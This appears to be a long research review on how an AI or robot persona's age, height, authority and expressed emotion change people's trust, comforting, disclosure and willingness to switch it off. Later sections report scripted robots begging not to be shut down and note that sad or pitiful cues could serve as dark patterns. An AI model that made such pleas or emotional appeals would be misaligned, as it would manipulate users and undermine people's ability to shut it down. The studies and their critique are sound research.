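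The listener's age mattered far more than the voice's age. People over 65 were considerably more willing to rely on the advice than young adults (6.07 against 5.40), whichever voice gave it. Young adults did not consistently prefer the younger voices, and older participants trusted all four about equally. Developers worried about excessive deference to a medical assistant should therefore probably pay more attention to who uses it than to how old it sounds.

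In their written comments, participants called the older male voice knowledgeable eight times and unfriendly nine times. They called the younger male voice knowledgeable four times and never called it unfriendly. If the pattern is real, an older voice seems more competent but less warm, which might leave overall trust about the same. But the counts are small, and the extra processing may have made the older voice sound less natural, which people may have judged harshly. Seven comments described the younger male voice as human-like, and none described the older one that way.

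### Older faces

Researchers who use pictures can avoid the problem of unrecognisable ages by writing the age on each picture. Liu, Wang and colleagues did this in *Credibility of AI generated and human video doctors* (2025), a survey of 294 people in Changsha, China. They showed participants AI-generated images of doctors labelled as 25, 40 and 60 years old, and asked how credible each would be as the presenter of an online health video. On a scale from 3 to 15, the median credibility score was 10 for the 25-year-old, 12 for the 40-year-old and 14 for the 60-year-old.

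This is the clearest result in favour of an older persona. Another 300 people rated pictures of real people labelled with the same ages, and the medians were almost identical to those in the first survey, at 11, 12 and 14. In both surveys, the typical participant scored the 60-year-old three points higher than the 25-year-old. A 60-year-old human doctor has usually had decades of practice, and people seem to have carried that assumption over to an AI doctor labelled 60, which has had none.

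The average age gap in ratings was as large for AI doctors as for human ones, so it is strange that Liu and colleagues conclude that AI doctors can help patients avoid being influenced by age stereotypes. They did find that heavier users of social media showed a smaller age gap when they rated AI doctors, but not when they rated human ones.

The survey probably exaggerates how much age matters in practice. Each participant compared three doctors who differed mainly in their printed ages, which made the researchers' question fairly obvious, and no one had to act on any advice. Patients who open a health app see a single doctor, usually without an age label, and hear what the doctor recommends.

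In *How Do Bias Strategies and Appearance Shape Avatar Preferences?* (2025), Ozono, Schindler and colleagues studied perceived age instead of varying the avatars' intended age. They created 12 health avatars, all meant to look like people in their late twenties, which differed in sex, ethnicity (Asian, Caucasian or Arab) and clothing (a white coat or a T-shirt). They asked 66 people from Japan, Germany, Egypt and Russia to guess each avatar's age and rate how willing they would be to accept health advice from it.

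Ozono and colleagues report that participants from all four countries considered older-looking avatars more trustworthy. This seems to be based largely on written comments, since they don't report a test of whether perceived age predicted willingness to take advice. Their own averages raise doubts about it:

| Participants | Highest-rated avatar | Its perceived age | Perceived age of the oldest-looking avatar |
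|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (15 people) | Asian woman in a white coat | 27.3 | 38.7 |
| Germany (11) | Asian man in a white coat | 28.8 | 32.6 |
| Egypt (12) | Asian man in a white coat | 28.2 | 32.1 |
| Russia (28) | Arab man in a white coat | 29.7 | 29.7 |

Only the Russian group preferred the avatar they thought was oldest. The Japanese group preferred the youngest-looking of the six avatars in white coats. The coat had a much clearer effect, as every nationality rated avatars in coats higher than those in T-shirts. It also made avatars look older in nearly every comparison, so any link between perceived age and trust may be due to the coat. The Russian group's favourite, the Arab man, also had a beard, so his popularity could come from his apparent age, his profession or his face.

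The guesses also varied widely between countries. Japanese participants thought the Asian man in a T-shirt was nearly 30, while Russian and Egyptian participants thought he was under 19. The exact figures are unreliable with groups this small, but a gap of 11 years suggests that designers can't assume users will see the age they intended. It's also a reason for experimenters to ask participants how old a persona seems, which many don't do.

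Unrealistic pictures of an old character may not trigger age stereotypes. In *Bits and Biases* (2025), people watched recorded conversations with a chatbot called Dave, who appeared as either a young or an old man. In one experiment, they judged both versions equally warm and competent. In another, with a more realistic Dave, they judged the young one warmer. The experiments measured only impressions, so they don't show whether anyone would have taken Dave's advice.

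There is very little evidence on elderly personas. The claim that people defer more to them rests mostly on one set of picture ratings from a single Chinese city, and the oldest doctor in the pictures was 60. No one in these experiments acted on advice from a character who seemed to be 70 or 80. The researchers also never made an old character seem frail, so the experiments don't show whether frailty would cancel out the benefit of apparent experience.

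### Short robots and robots in charge

People associate height, like age, with status, and tall people tend to be more persuasive. If people defer to robots because the robots seem to have high status, they should comply more with a tall robot than with a short one.

In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) found the reverse. Their robot was a wheeled service table with no face or voice, built from stackable modules so that they could make it 95 cm or 132 cm tall without changing anything else. Forty-four students came to a laboratory at Reichman University in Israel for what they thought was a short computer task. Afterwards, the researcher left the room to arrange their course credits, and the table rolled in carrying a tablet. A message on the screen invited them to fill in a questionnaire of 300 questions. They could stop after every 25.

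Students answered an average of 132.9 questions with the short table and 80.6 with the tall one. They thought the experiment was finished and were giving up their own time, so this was real compliance. The difference is large, but the evidence for it is borderline (p = 0.05), and nearly as many students picked up the tablet from the tall table (15 of 22) as from the short one (17 of 22).

Students rated the two tables about the same for warmth and competence, but the tall one made them more uncomfortable (2.74 against 1.87 on a nine-point scale). In interviews, they more often called the short one cute or nice. Faber and colleagues think people complied more with the short one because they had a better impression of it. They also suggest that a short robot may seem childlike or vulnerable, but acknowledge that their results provide no evidence for this. Discomfort with the tall table seems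 the simpler explanation, since a service table doesn't look much like a child.

Height may work differently when a person operates the robot. Faber and colleagues cite an experiment by Rae and colleagues on telepresence robots, which let someone attend a meeting remotely through a screen on wheels. When the robot was shorter than the participant, its operator had less authority. People may associate height with authority in a robot that stands in for a human, but not in a table that asks for a favour.

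A robot's job can also give it status. In Saunderson and Nejat's *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (2021), 32 people did memory and attention tasks with Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot. They gave an answer, heard Pepper's suggestion and then gave a final answer, so the researchers could measure how far they moved towards the suggestion. Pepper was the experimenter and ran the session alone for half of the participants, while for the rest Saunderson was the experimenter and introduced Pepper as a helper.

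People followed the robot Pepper more when it acted as a peer than as an authority. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, Pepper was about 60% persuasive as a peer, but as an authority it was about 25% persuasive with men and 45% with women. That is a big drop on a measure of real behaviour, although the gap between men and women is based on only 16 people.

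Saunderson and Nejat suggest that people didn't accept a robot as a legitimate authority, or felt that it threatened their independence. The presence of a human researcher in only the peer condition could also have contributed. That researcher vouched for the robot, while participants in the authority condition walked into a room with no human in it. Saunderson recalls that most of them were visibly uncomfortable for the first half-minute or longer. To separate the effect of the robot's authority from that of the researcher's reassurance, a researcher would have to be present in both conditions and put Pepper in charge in only one.

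Pepper also controlled money, offering rewards for correct answers in one round of tasks and threatening penalties for wrong ones in another. It was more persuasive when it offered rewards. According to the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures*, the rewards came first. If that was the order for everyone, some of the difference might be due to tiredness, or to people learning how useful Pepper's suggestions were.

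Authority does not always reduce a robot's influence. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people complied more with a robot that seemed to have greater authority than the experimenter. In another, people who worked with both a human and a robot were more influenced by whichever had the authority. The effect may depend on whether people accept that the robot has a right to be in charge.

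Some evidence suggests that a robot can get people to comply by seeming emotional or afraid. Popular Science reports that in an earlier experiment by Saunderson, a robot was more persuasive when it made emotional appeals, such as saying it would be sad if the person didn't help, than when it claimed ability, such as saying it could count perfectly. People were swayed even though they knew the robot had no such feelings. Faber and colleagues describe an experiment by Moshkina in which people responded sooner and faster to a robot's request to evacuate when it showed nervousness and fear.

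These vulnerability cues seem to have increased deference, whereas the robots that Oudah and colleagues described as able to feel pain attracted generosity without extra trust. The two findings are compatible because a person can change an answer to please a sad robot without believing that the robot is right. Fear is harder to interpret, since people may have left quickly because the robot's fear suggested real danger, not because they felt sorry for it.

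### Advice from language models

Most of these robots followed a script or had an operator. A language-model chatbot can give reasons for its advice, answer objections and adapt to the user, which could make its face or stated age matter less. But a longer conversation also gives it many more chances to display a persona.

Recent experiments with such chatbots have mostly varied characteristics other than age. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) gave financial advisers either an extroverted or a conscientious personality. The conscientious one guided people better, but people could end up trusting the adviser that gave them worse advice more. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) examines how warmth and personalisation affect trust and reliance. Work on warmth is relevant because childlike cues tend to make a character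 seem warmer, but a warm adult and a child may affect someone choosing a pension quite differently.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest reason not to infer behaviour from ratings. Participants made a donation decision with real money after talking with a chatbot, after talking with another person, or without advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The chatbots also shared more facts and gave their opinions more often. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups.

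That experiment compared machines with people rather than young personas with old ones, and donations may be unusually hard to influence because people already have views about charity. Still, if an adviser can seem more trustworthy and convincing without changing what people do with their money, a slight difference in trust between two voices is weak evidence of whether anyone would follow their advice.

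### Whether maturity produces deference

Looking or sounding mature probably makes a system more credible when age suggests professional experience. The ratings of AI doctors and the comments about knowledgeable male voices support this. But the effect seems to be small or absent when people hear the advice, and Goodman's older man did slightly worse than the younger one. No experiment here shows that people follow advice from a mature-seeming system more than from a young-seeming one.

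The results on height and authority cast doubt on a simple rule that higher status brings more deference, but they don't refute the idea that maturity helps. Running an experiment implies a right to give orders, whereas a doctor's grey hair implies only experience with the problem. People may resent being given orders by a robot but welcome signs of experience. The tasks also differ, since Faber's students were doing the robot a favour, not following its advice.

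The evidence on childlike personas is also weak. Round eyes led people to stake a little more in a game, but none of these experiments compared advice from an apparent child with the same advice from an apparent adult. The expectation that people would defer less to the child comes mainly from research on how people judge human faces and minds.

Language models make the missing experiment fairly cheap to run. Researchers could give the same written advice to a child, a middle-aged and an elderly persona, assign each participant to one of them, ask how old it seemed, and pay participants for correct final answers. Some of the advice should be wrong, because people who follow correct advice may simply have recognised that it was good. If participants accept confident mistakes more often from the elderly persona than from the middle-aged one, the persona has changed their judgement.

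## Experiments on helping a system and confiding in it

A persona that gives unconvincing advice might still be good at getting people to comfort it, correct its mistakes or tell it about their lives. The evidence comes from two fairly separate groups of experiments. Studies with toys have varied how babyish the toy is, while those with chatbots and talking robots have mostly varied what the system says about its feelings and failings.

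### Handling babyish toys

In 2025 Feng and colleagues reported an experiment in which people handled five robotic plush toys for a minute each. The toys varied in how babylike their shapes and voices were, and people treated the more babylike ones in a more caring way. Making an already babylike toy more babylike increased caring behavior less than making a plain one somewhat babylike.

Feng's volunteers held the toys, which makes this better evidence of protectiveness than picture ratings. But the test was easy, because most people know what to do with a plush toy and being nice to it for a minute takes little effort. The sessions were also too short to show whether anyone would still bother the next day.

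Diminishing gains are a milder version of the limit Chen and Jia found with photographs of robots. Designers who want people to care for a robot may therefore get much of the benefit by making it only somewhat babyish.

The voice is harder to interpret than the shape because an infant's voice may convey need as well as youth, since babies use their voices largely to get something. In *A Minimal Design of a Human Infant Presence*, Sumioka, Yamato and colleagues (2021) describe a baby-sized robot with no facial features, designed for older people with dementia. They report that a recording of a real infant's voice made the robot seem more human and helped people interact with it. To find out whether youth or need matters more, an experimenter could compare how people respond to the same toy when it babbles contentedly and when it cries.

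### Comforting a chatbot that makes mistakes

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, tested whether people would be kind to a chatbot that had given them wrong answers, but did not examine age. The researchers told online participants that they would be talking to an AI, then had them label 20 images with its help, for example choosing between a cat and an owl. The chatbot suggested the right label for the first 12 images and the wrong one for the last eight. It then apologised and blamed its working conditions, including poor cooling, dust and long hours. Participants replied four times during this conversation.

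Half of the 244 participants talked to a version of the chatbot called "Jamie", pictured as the back of a cartoon person's head, and half to one called "AI-Bot-002", pictured as a robot. Half read messages full of sadness, self-blame and helplessness, while the others read a factual account of the same problems. Half saw emojis. The team combined these features in every possible way, so they could estimate the effect of each one separately.

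Raters scored how supportive each reply was on a scale from 1 to 9. Emotional wording, emojis and the name Jamie instead of AI-Bot-002 all raised the scores. Li and colleagues analysed logarithms of the scores. Converted back to the original scale, the average was about 3.0 with emotional wording and 2.2 without it, and about 2.9 for Jamie and 2.4 for AI-Bot-002. Emojis had about the same effect as emotional wording. The version with all three features averaged about 4.4, and the version with none averaged 1.7.

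A score of 3 or below means the reply offered no emotional support, and 4 to 6 means limited support, such as telling the chatbot not to worry. So even the most human-seeming version got only mild reassurance on average, and the others mostly got less.

Emotional wording was the only feature that reliably increased people's overall willingness to help the chatbot in future, for instance by correcting a wrong label. It raised the average from 3.76 to 4.11 out of 5. Emotional wording accounted for about 15% of the variation in how sympathetic people said they felt, 5% of the variation in how supportive their messages were, and under 2% of the variation in their willingness to help. People can feel quite sorry for a chatbot without planning to do much about it. (Most were fairly willing to help even the unemotional version, which left little room for improvement.)

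The effect on comforting may also arise partly because comfort is a more natural reply to some versions of the chatbot than to others. A factual report about a cooling system gives people little reason to offer comfort, and the raters gave low scores to replies that ignored the chatbot's feelings, even though some versions expressed hardly any. The question about future help doesn't have this problem, and the effect on people's answers to it was small.

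Li and colleagues think that emotional wording works by increasing empathy. Their statistics fit this explanation, but participants reported their empathy in a survey after the conversation, when they had already comforted the chatbot or declined to. Someone who has just written four kind messages may conclude from those messages that they felt sympathetic.

The team also asked people why they had or hadn't comforted the chatbot. Thirty-five people who had talked to Jamie said they imagined themselves in its position, and some called it "him" or "her". Thirty-eight people who had seen the emotional wording said its display of emotion made them sympathetic. Even some who saw only emojis thought the chatbot was sad. One of them wrote, "I know it can't really feel emotions", but comforted it anyway, and another thought it would be cruel not to comfort it.

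Those who refused mostly said that the chatbot was a program with no real feelings, so there was nobody to comfort. One argued that if it was sad, this was only because someone had programmed it to be. Both groups could agree about what the chatbot was but differed over whether a display of sadness calls for kindness when nobody feels it, and a label saying "this is an AI" doesn't settle that question.

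Nine people who saw all three features said the chatbot felt like a real person, a reason nobody in the other groups gave. Li and colleagues suggest that human features may have a disproportionate effect once enough of them are combined to reach a tipping point. The statistical evidence for this is borderline (p = 0.056), and the version with all three features did not reliably draw more support than the one with emotional wording and emojis but no human name.

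They recommend that designers use emotional expressions to encourage people to help AI systems. They suggest that a companion chatbot could express sadness so that users get the satisfaction of consoling it. Some users may enjoy this, but a company could use the same feature to make them feel needed and keep them coming back, which is why some critics class such cues as dark patterns.

### Answering one disclosure with another

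Psychologists call the tendency to answer one disclosure with another "reciprocity". If a new acquaintance tells you about their divorce, for example, you may feel that you should share something personal in return. This tendency is part of a more general norm that exists across cultures and makes people feel obliged to return favours, according to *The role of individual recognition in shaping empathy and trust* (Tsumura and Yamada, 2025).

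The idea extends to machines that help people. In Tsumura and Yamada's own experiment, 392 people worked alongside several on-screen agents on a typing task too long to finish in the time allowed. People felt more trust and empathy toward an agent when it completed the remaining typing for them, and also toward similar-looking agents that hadn't helped. A system can therefore gain people's sympathy by being useful, without seeming weak.

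A chatbot's disclosures about itself are usually fictional, since it has no personal life to talk about. *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021) describes an experiment, first published with colleagues in 2020, that tested whether people still disclose in return. The chatbot told participants at the start that it drew on the background and experience of a human counsellor. It had no stated age or sex, and its picture showed a handshake instead of a face.

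Forty-seven university students in Japan talked to the chatbot for about seven to ten minutes a day for three weeks. Every session began with questions about their mood and their day. Every other day, the session ended with two sensitive questions, such as whether they had ever suffered abuse or how they would prefer to die. They could skip any question. During these parts, the chatbot gave everyone the same brief, neutral replies.

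The groups differed only in the small talk in between. The chatbot shared its own thoughts and feelings with one group, made only general remarks to a second, and made no small talk with a third. So if the first group revealed more when asked the sensitive questions, warmer reactions to their answers couldn't be the reason.

People whose chatbot shared its feelings wrote the longest answers to the sensitive questions, followed by those whose chatbot made general remarks and then those who had no small talk. Both small-talk groups also revealed more about their feelings than the group without it. But the chatbot that shared its feelings did not reliably get people to reveal more feelings than the one that made general remarks. This is the fairest comparison, because both groups had small talk on the same topics. The results suggest that hearing the chatbot share its feelings led people to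 write longer answers, while some of the extra emotional depth may have come just from having chatted first.

The three groups did not differ reliably in how much factual information they disclosed in either part of the session. In the daily journal, they also didn't differ in how much they revealed about their feelings, and people generally revealed less as the weeks went on. With the sensitive questions, the differences in how much they revealed about their thoughts and feelings grew after the first week or so, so a single-session experiment might have missed them.

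The evidence on length may also be weaker than the reported significance suggests. As Lee describes it, the analysis allowed for differences between questions but not between individual students. With about 16 students per group, a few talkative ones could explain part of the gap.

Lee also surveyed the students after the first and third weeks. All the scales ran from 1 to 7.

| | No small talk | Small talk with general remarks | Small talk with shared feelings |
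|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy, week 1 to week 3 | 4.43 to 4.75 | 4.38 to 5.13 | 4.93 to 5.87 |
| Trust, week 1 to week 3 | 4.8 to 5.31 | 5.6 to 6.0 | 6.0 to 6.3 |

Intimacy rose significantly only in the group whose chatbot shared its feelings. Trust did not rise significantly in any group, though both small-talk groups trusted the chatbot more than the third group did. So a chatbot that shares its feelings may increase intimacy more than trust.

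In interviews, one student from the first group gave a clear example of reciprocity: "I felt it was my responsibility to answer its questions seriously." The chatbot also raised expectations it couldn't meet. Another student in that group confided in it hoping for advice, got none, and concluded that it didn't care. The chatbot mainly followed a script, whereas a modern language model could have responded to what the student had said, though not necessarily well.

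People may also open up after a chatbot does because its disclosure shows them what kind of answer to give, without making them feel obliged. In *Self-Disclosing Chatbot*, Park, Park and Seo present a chatbot that shares its own worries before asking students about theirs. Students who used it named the causes of their stress more concretely than those who used an otherwise identical chatbot that shared nothing. Stress scores based on the conversations also matched a standard questionnaire more often. Agreement within one point was 0.94, compared with 0.86 for the other chatbot.

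An example could easily produce that result. If someone says they are worried about a deadline on Friday, "exams" may seem too brief an answer. This explanation fits Lee's experiment less well, because the disclosures came during small talk and the sensitive questions were on other subjects, though the disclosures could still have shown students how much to write. A developer who only wants clearer answers could provide a sample answer from an imaginary student instead of pretending that the chatbot has worries.

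### Robots that admit mistakes to a team

Groups provide another test of reciprocity, because a robot's admission might also affect how people treat each other. In *The Ripple Effects of Vulnerability* (2018), Sebo, Traeger and colleagues put 105 people into teams of three, each with a robot, and compared teams whose robot made vulnerable remarks with teams whose robot didn't. People on teams with the vulnerable robot engaged with it more, and were more likely to explain their own mistakes to the team and to console teammates who had made mistakes.

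Explaining a mistake to near-strangers is a small act of confiding, so this is evidence that people reciprocated in their behaviour. Their consoling of each other is arguably more interesting, because it suggests that a robot's show of weakness can make a whole group gentler.

In a later, larger experiment, reported in *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team*, Traeger, Sebo and colleagues (2020) had 51 groups of three people play 30 rounds of a railway-building game on tablets with Nao, a small humanoid robot. A round succeeded only if all four players completed their tracks. The researchers rigged the game so that every player, including the robot, failed twice, and people felt responsible for their failures. After each round, the robot made a vulnerable remark, stated a neutral fact about the score or stayed silent, depending on the group.

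People who played with the vulnerable robot talked for an average of 254 seconds over the game, compared with 124 seconds with the neutral robot and 120 with the silent one. Most of this was conversation between the humans. Only about 12% of the talk addressed to a particular teammate went to the vulnerable robot, hardly more than the 11% for the neutral one. People seem to have become more talkative in general without becoming especially attached to the robot.

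They also described their groups as more positive and more fun, but no more supportive. Talking time was more equal with the vulnerable and neutral robots than with the silent one. It was no more equal with the vulnerable robot than with the neutral one, so any speech from the robot may have been enough to even it out.

It isn't clear that vulnerability made people talk. Traeger and colleagues counted jokes and personal stories as vulnerable remarks, along with admissions of error. One remark apologised for a mistake, but another boasted about the robot's undefeated soccer team, and a third was a pun about people crossing the railway. Independent judges did pick the intended remarks as more vulnerable by nearly three to one. But bad jokes also give people something to groan about together, unlike a running score. Testing one robot that only joked and another that only admitted mistakes would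 show how much each contributes.

### Whether people tell a childlike persona more

None of these experiments gave a chatbot a child's persona and then measured what people told it or how much they worried about privacy. Chen, Li and Ham (2024), in *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues*, examine how a chatbot's human-like appearance and conversational style affect people's tendency to disclose information, but a chatbot can look or sound human without seeming young. Any prediction about childlike personas therefore has to come from indirect evidence, which points both ways.

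People who see a childlike chatbot the way they usually see baby-faced people might expect it not to judge them, and might find it hard to imagine it misusing what they say. If it also talked about its own feelings, they might feel obliged to talk about theirs.

Lee's students, however, found it easy to talk about embarrassing subjects because they didn't have to consider the chatbot. One explained, "I don't have to care about the chatbot", and said that even an anonymous stranger online would be different, because a stranger has feelings. A persona that makes people feel protective could make these subjects harder to talk about. Adults don't usually tell children about their sex lives or about being abused, and some might hesitate to tell a machine that talks like a child.

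If both arguments are right, the effect should depend on the topic. People might tell a childlike chatbot less about things that would upset a child and more about their hobbies, family and daily routine, which may be enough for an advertiser. A study that counted only total words could miss both changes.

People can reveal a lot while worrying about their privacy, and they can trust a character while distrusting the company behind it. The students in Lee's study knew that researchers would read their conversations, but several said they felt comfortable anyway. One said, "I'm facing only the chatbot when giving my answers". In a later phase, the chatbot introduced a mental health professional who would see what the students had shared, and they kept confiding in the chatbot as deeply as before.

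So people may forget that humans will read their answers even when a chatbot has only a picture of a handshake. A childlike persona could make this worse, but it isn't needed for this to happen. The students were also volunteers in a university project and may have had good reason to trust the people reading their answers. They might have been warier of a commercial app.

### Apparent age and expressed emotion

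These experiments provide more evidence about emotion than about age, because the differences in each came from what the system said. People comforted Li's chatbot more when it used emotional wording, whichever name and picture it had. Lee's chatbot used the same handshake picture for everybody, and Traeger's robot looked the same to every group.

Similarly, Tsumura and Yamada found in earlier work that an agent's disclosures about itself increased people's empathy regardless of what the agent looked like, especially when the disclosure suited the situation. If that holds for chatbots in general, users would probably still feel much of the same sympathy if a company replaced a sad child character with an equally sad adult. Removing the sadness might reduce their sympathy more than changing the age would.

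Appearance still has some effects of its own. Besides the plush toys, Zhang and Liu cite research in which people forgave service failures more readily when an AI assistant was cute. This is a little surprising given the court findings on baby-faced people, but it is much easier to forgive a hotel's chatbot for a wrong answer than to excuse a person whose carelessness hurt somebody.

Cuteness can also come from playfulness or a funny way of talking, so people may forgive a cute assistant without thinking of it as a child. Emotional wording is also hard to separate from age, because a character that is helpless and blames itself may seem younger than one that calmly lists its faults. Li and colleagues didn't ask people how old the chatbot seemed, so part of the effect of expressed emotion could come from the chatbot seeming younger.

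### Cute chatbots and dishonest customers

If cute systems make people gentler, one might expect them to make people behave better too. Zhang and Liu cite work suggesting that reminders of childhood make people think of goodness and moral purity. According to one article they cite, adults behave better when there are teddy bears in the room.

Zhang and Liu also cite a contrary result. In *Do cute language style chatbots make consumers more unethical?* (2025), Chen, Ke, Wu and Zhang found that a chatbot's cute way of talking made consumers behave less ethically. According to Zhang and Liu's summary, it did so by improving people's moral self-concept, or how good a person they believed they were.

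This resembles what psychologists call moral licensing, in which people who feel secure about their own goodness allow themselves a small wrong. A customer who has just been sweet to a chatbot may feel kind, and so feel free to exaggerate a complaint to get a refund. The finding concerns cute language, so it doesn't show that a babyish face or a stated age of seven would have the same effect.

Customers may be more tempted to cheat a machine than a person. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, attribute this to people expecting to feel less guilty. Making a chatbot cute may not restore that guilt, even if it makes the chatbot seem more like someone who could be hurt, because a false refund claim hurts the shop, and a customer can be fond of the chatbot while cheating its owner. A retailer that adopts a cute chatbot to calm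 angry customers could end up with politer conversations and more false claims.

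## Experiments on switching a robot off

Comforting a chatbot or being gentle with a plush toy takes little effort, and some people may do it just to be polite. Leaving a robot on when everyone expects you to switch it off is a stronger sign of protectiveness. It is also easy to score, since people either switch the robot off or don't. In most of these experiments, people spend a few minutes with a robot, which then says it does not want to be switched off.

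### A begging robot and a dial

*Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) takes its idea from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL slows down and sings as an astronaut disconnects it. People played Mastermind, a code-breaking game, for eight minutes with iCat, a 38 cm tall cat-like robot. The robot gave some people intelligent suggestions and others poor ones. It also either asked politely to make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn.

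The written instructions warned that switching iCat off would erase its memory and personality forever. After the game, the experimenter used a walkie-talkie to tell the person, who was alone with the robot, to switch it off. The robot immediately started begging, saying things like "You are not going to switch me off are you?" The off switch was a dial, and the further people turned it, the more slowly iCat spoke.

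All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off, although they were free to leave it on and nobody pressured them. They took an average of 34.5 seconds with the intelligent, polite robot, 17.7 seconds with the unintelligent, polite one, 15.3 seconds with the intelligent, pushy one, and 11.8 seconds with the unintelligent, pushy one.

These averages are imprecise because each version had only 8 to 11 people, and the effect of intelligence was barely significant (p = 0.048). The robot begged in every version, so the experiment can't show whether begging made a difference.

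Bartneck and colleagues think people hesitated more to switch off the intelligent robot because it seemed more alive. They also consider whether it merely seemed more expensive. Fondness is a poor explanation for the difference, because people said they enjoyed playing with the unintelligent robot more.

### Pleading when people have a choice

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) added the missing comparison with a silent robot. Eighty-five people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, the small humanoid robot that Traeger and colleagues also used. The participants planned a week of activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta.

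With half of the participants, the robot Nao was sociable. It joked about eating a pizza as big as itself and said it was looking forward to its birthday, when it hoped to get cake and many presents. With the others, it was polite but kept to the task. The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that participants could switch the robot off if they wanted to. For about half the people in each group, Nao then cried "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not get light again.

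Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't. The gap was 28 percentage points, but with groups this small the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 42 points. Conversation style had no reliable effect on the decision.

The team also timed how long people waited before first trying to switch the robot off, starting the clock after any plea had ended:

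| | Plea | No plea |
|---|---|---|
| **Sociable conversation** | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| **Task-focused conversation** | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

Horstmann and colleagues had expected people to hesitate longest after a sociable conversation. They suggest that the plea was more confusing from a robot that had so far shown no feelings, and that people needed time to make sense of it. That seems plausible, but times in the slowest group varied so much that a few very slow people could account for much of the difference. The averages also exclude everyone who left the robot on, who may have been the most reluctant.

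People liked the sociable robot more, and those who liked it more felt more stressed afterwards. How much they liked it did not explain how long they hesitated. A friendly manner may therefore make switching a robot off less pleasant without making people less likely to do it.

The 14 people who left Nao on could give more than one reason. Eight said they felt sorry for it because they thought it was afraid, and six didn't want to act against its will. One of the six wrote, "Because Nao said he does not want to be switched off". Three mentioned having a free choice, two wondered whether the robot would keep interacting, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. Some of these reasons had little to do with protecting the robot.

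People might leave a robot on because they pity it for being frightened or because they respect its wishes. Horstmann and colleagues emphasise respect, arguing that an objection makes the robot seem to have a will of its own. The robot in their experiment both objected and expressed fear, so the results can't show which mattered more. The distinction is important for persona design because a calm, confident adult character could object to being switched off without seeming vulnerable.

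### Pleading against an instruction

In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) gave 106 students in Hungary less freedom: the experimenter told them in advance to switch Nao off after a task. In the task, either the robot moved across a board of tiles or the students planned a route across it. When they were about to switch Nao off, it said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

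Thirty-five students, or 33%, did not switch the robot off at that point. Őrsi and colleagues describe them as complying with its request, but it would be more accurate to say that they stopped to object or to ask. The 35 include students who told the experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, that they didn't know what to do. Some may have wondered whether the robot was malfunctioning. The experimenter reassured undecided students that switching Nao off wouldn't harm it, and according to the description of the procedure, everyone switched it off in the end.

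In an experiment by Őrsi and colleagues, 34% of people gave in to a robot that had been their equal in the task, 29% to one they had supervised, and 36% to one they had only talked to. The researchers had expected people to give in more often to an equal than to a robot they had supervised, but these differences are well within chance. Supervisors did, however, decide faster when they switched the robot off and more slowly when they didn't.

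There was no silent robot for comparison, so it is unknown how much the plea contributed. *Ember-robot interakciók egyes pszichológiai aspektusai*, a thesis that reports the same result, adds that even the fastest group hesitated for an average of eight seconds. Horstmann's participants took four or five seconds to switch Nao off when it said nothing, but the difference could be due to the procedure.

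The evidence on attitudes is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says that positive attitudes to robots made people more likely to leave Nao on, but in a direct comparison, students who switched it off were not reliably more negative about robots than those who didn't (p = 0.39). A link appeared only in a statistical model that also included how tense and comfortable the students had felt, and the team chose this model after trying several others. That link does fit Horstmann's finding that, among people who strongly disliked robots, the plea made no difference to how long they hesitated.

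In the same model, students who reported more tension about the plea were more likely to leave the robot on. This might mean that a plea works by unsettling people as well as by winning their sympathy. But the students answered the questions about tension afterwards, and two of the four asked whether they had found it hard to decide. People who had just failed to follow the instruction would naturally say yes.

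### Dying or falling asleep

People can be uncomfortable switching off a robot even when it doesn't speak. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robotic arm leaned in and appeared to follow their work. The researcher then asked them to press its off switch so that it wouldn't overheat. For half of the students, all the motors cut out at once and the arm collapsed, as such robots normally do. For the others, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the motors stopped.

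Seventeen of the 20 students who saw the arm collapse described it negatively, often saying that it looked dead or dying. Only three of the 20 who saw it fold up described it negatively, and most of the others described it neutrally, for example as going to sleep. Students also rated the folding arm as somewhat more intelligent and lifelike.

The difference is large, and the arm had no face, voice or apparent age, so movement alone can work as a vulnerability cue. One student said that the collapsing arm looked helpless. Oberlender and Erel conclude that all the students treated the movement as if the arm were alive. This slightly overstates the evidence, because some of the descriptions they cite, such as that the arm had returned to its place or had broken down, could also describe a car.

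The students saw the arm collapse only after they had pressed the switch, so the sight couldn't have affected that decision, though it might affect the next one. Oberlender and Erel didn't measure hesitation or ask anyone to switch the arm off a second time. A manufacturer could use the gentler movement to spare customers an unpleasant moment, or a pitiful one to discourage them from switching the product off.

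### Orders to hurt a robot

When an experimenter insists, protectiveness rarely stops people from harming a robot. In *Exploring the abuse of robots*, Bartneck and Hu (2008) repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot in place of the human victim. Twenty people taught the robot word combinations and gave it what they thought was an electric shock after every mistake, adding 15 volts each time. The robot shook its arms, complained that the shocks hurt and said "Please, please stop." If people wanted to stop, the experimenter in the room urged them up to three times to go on.

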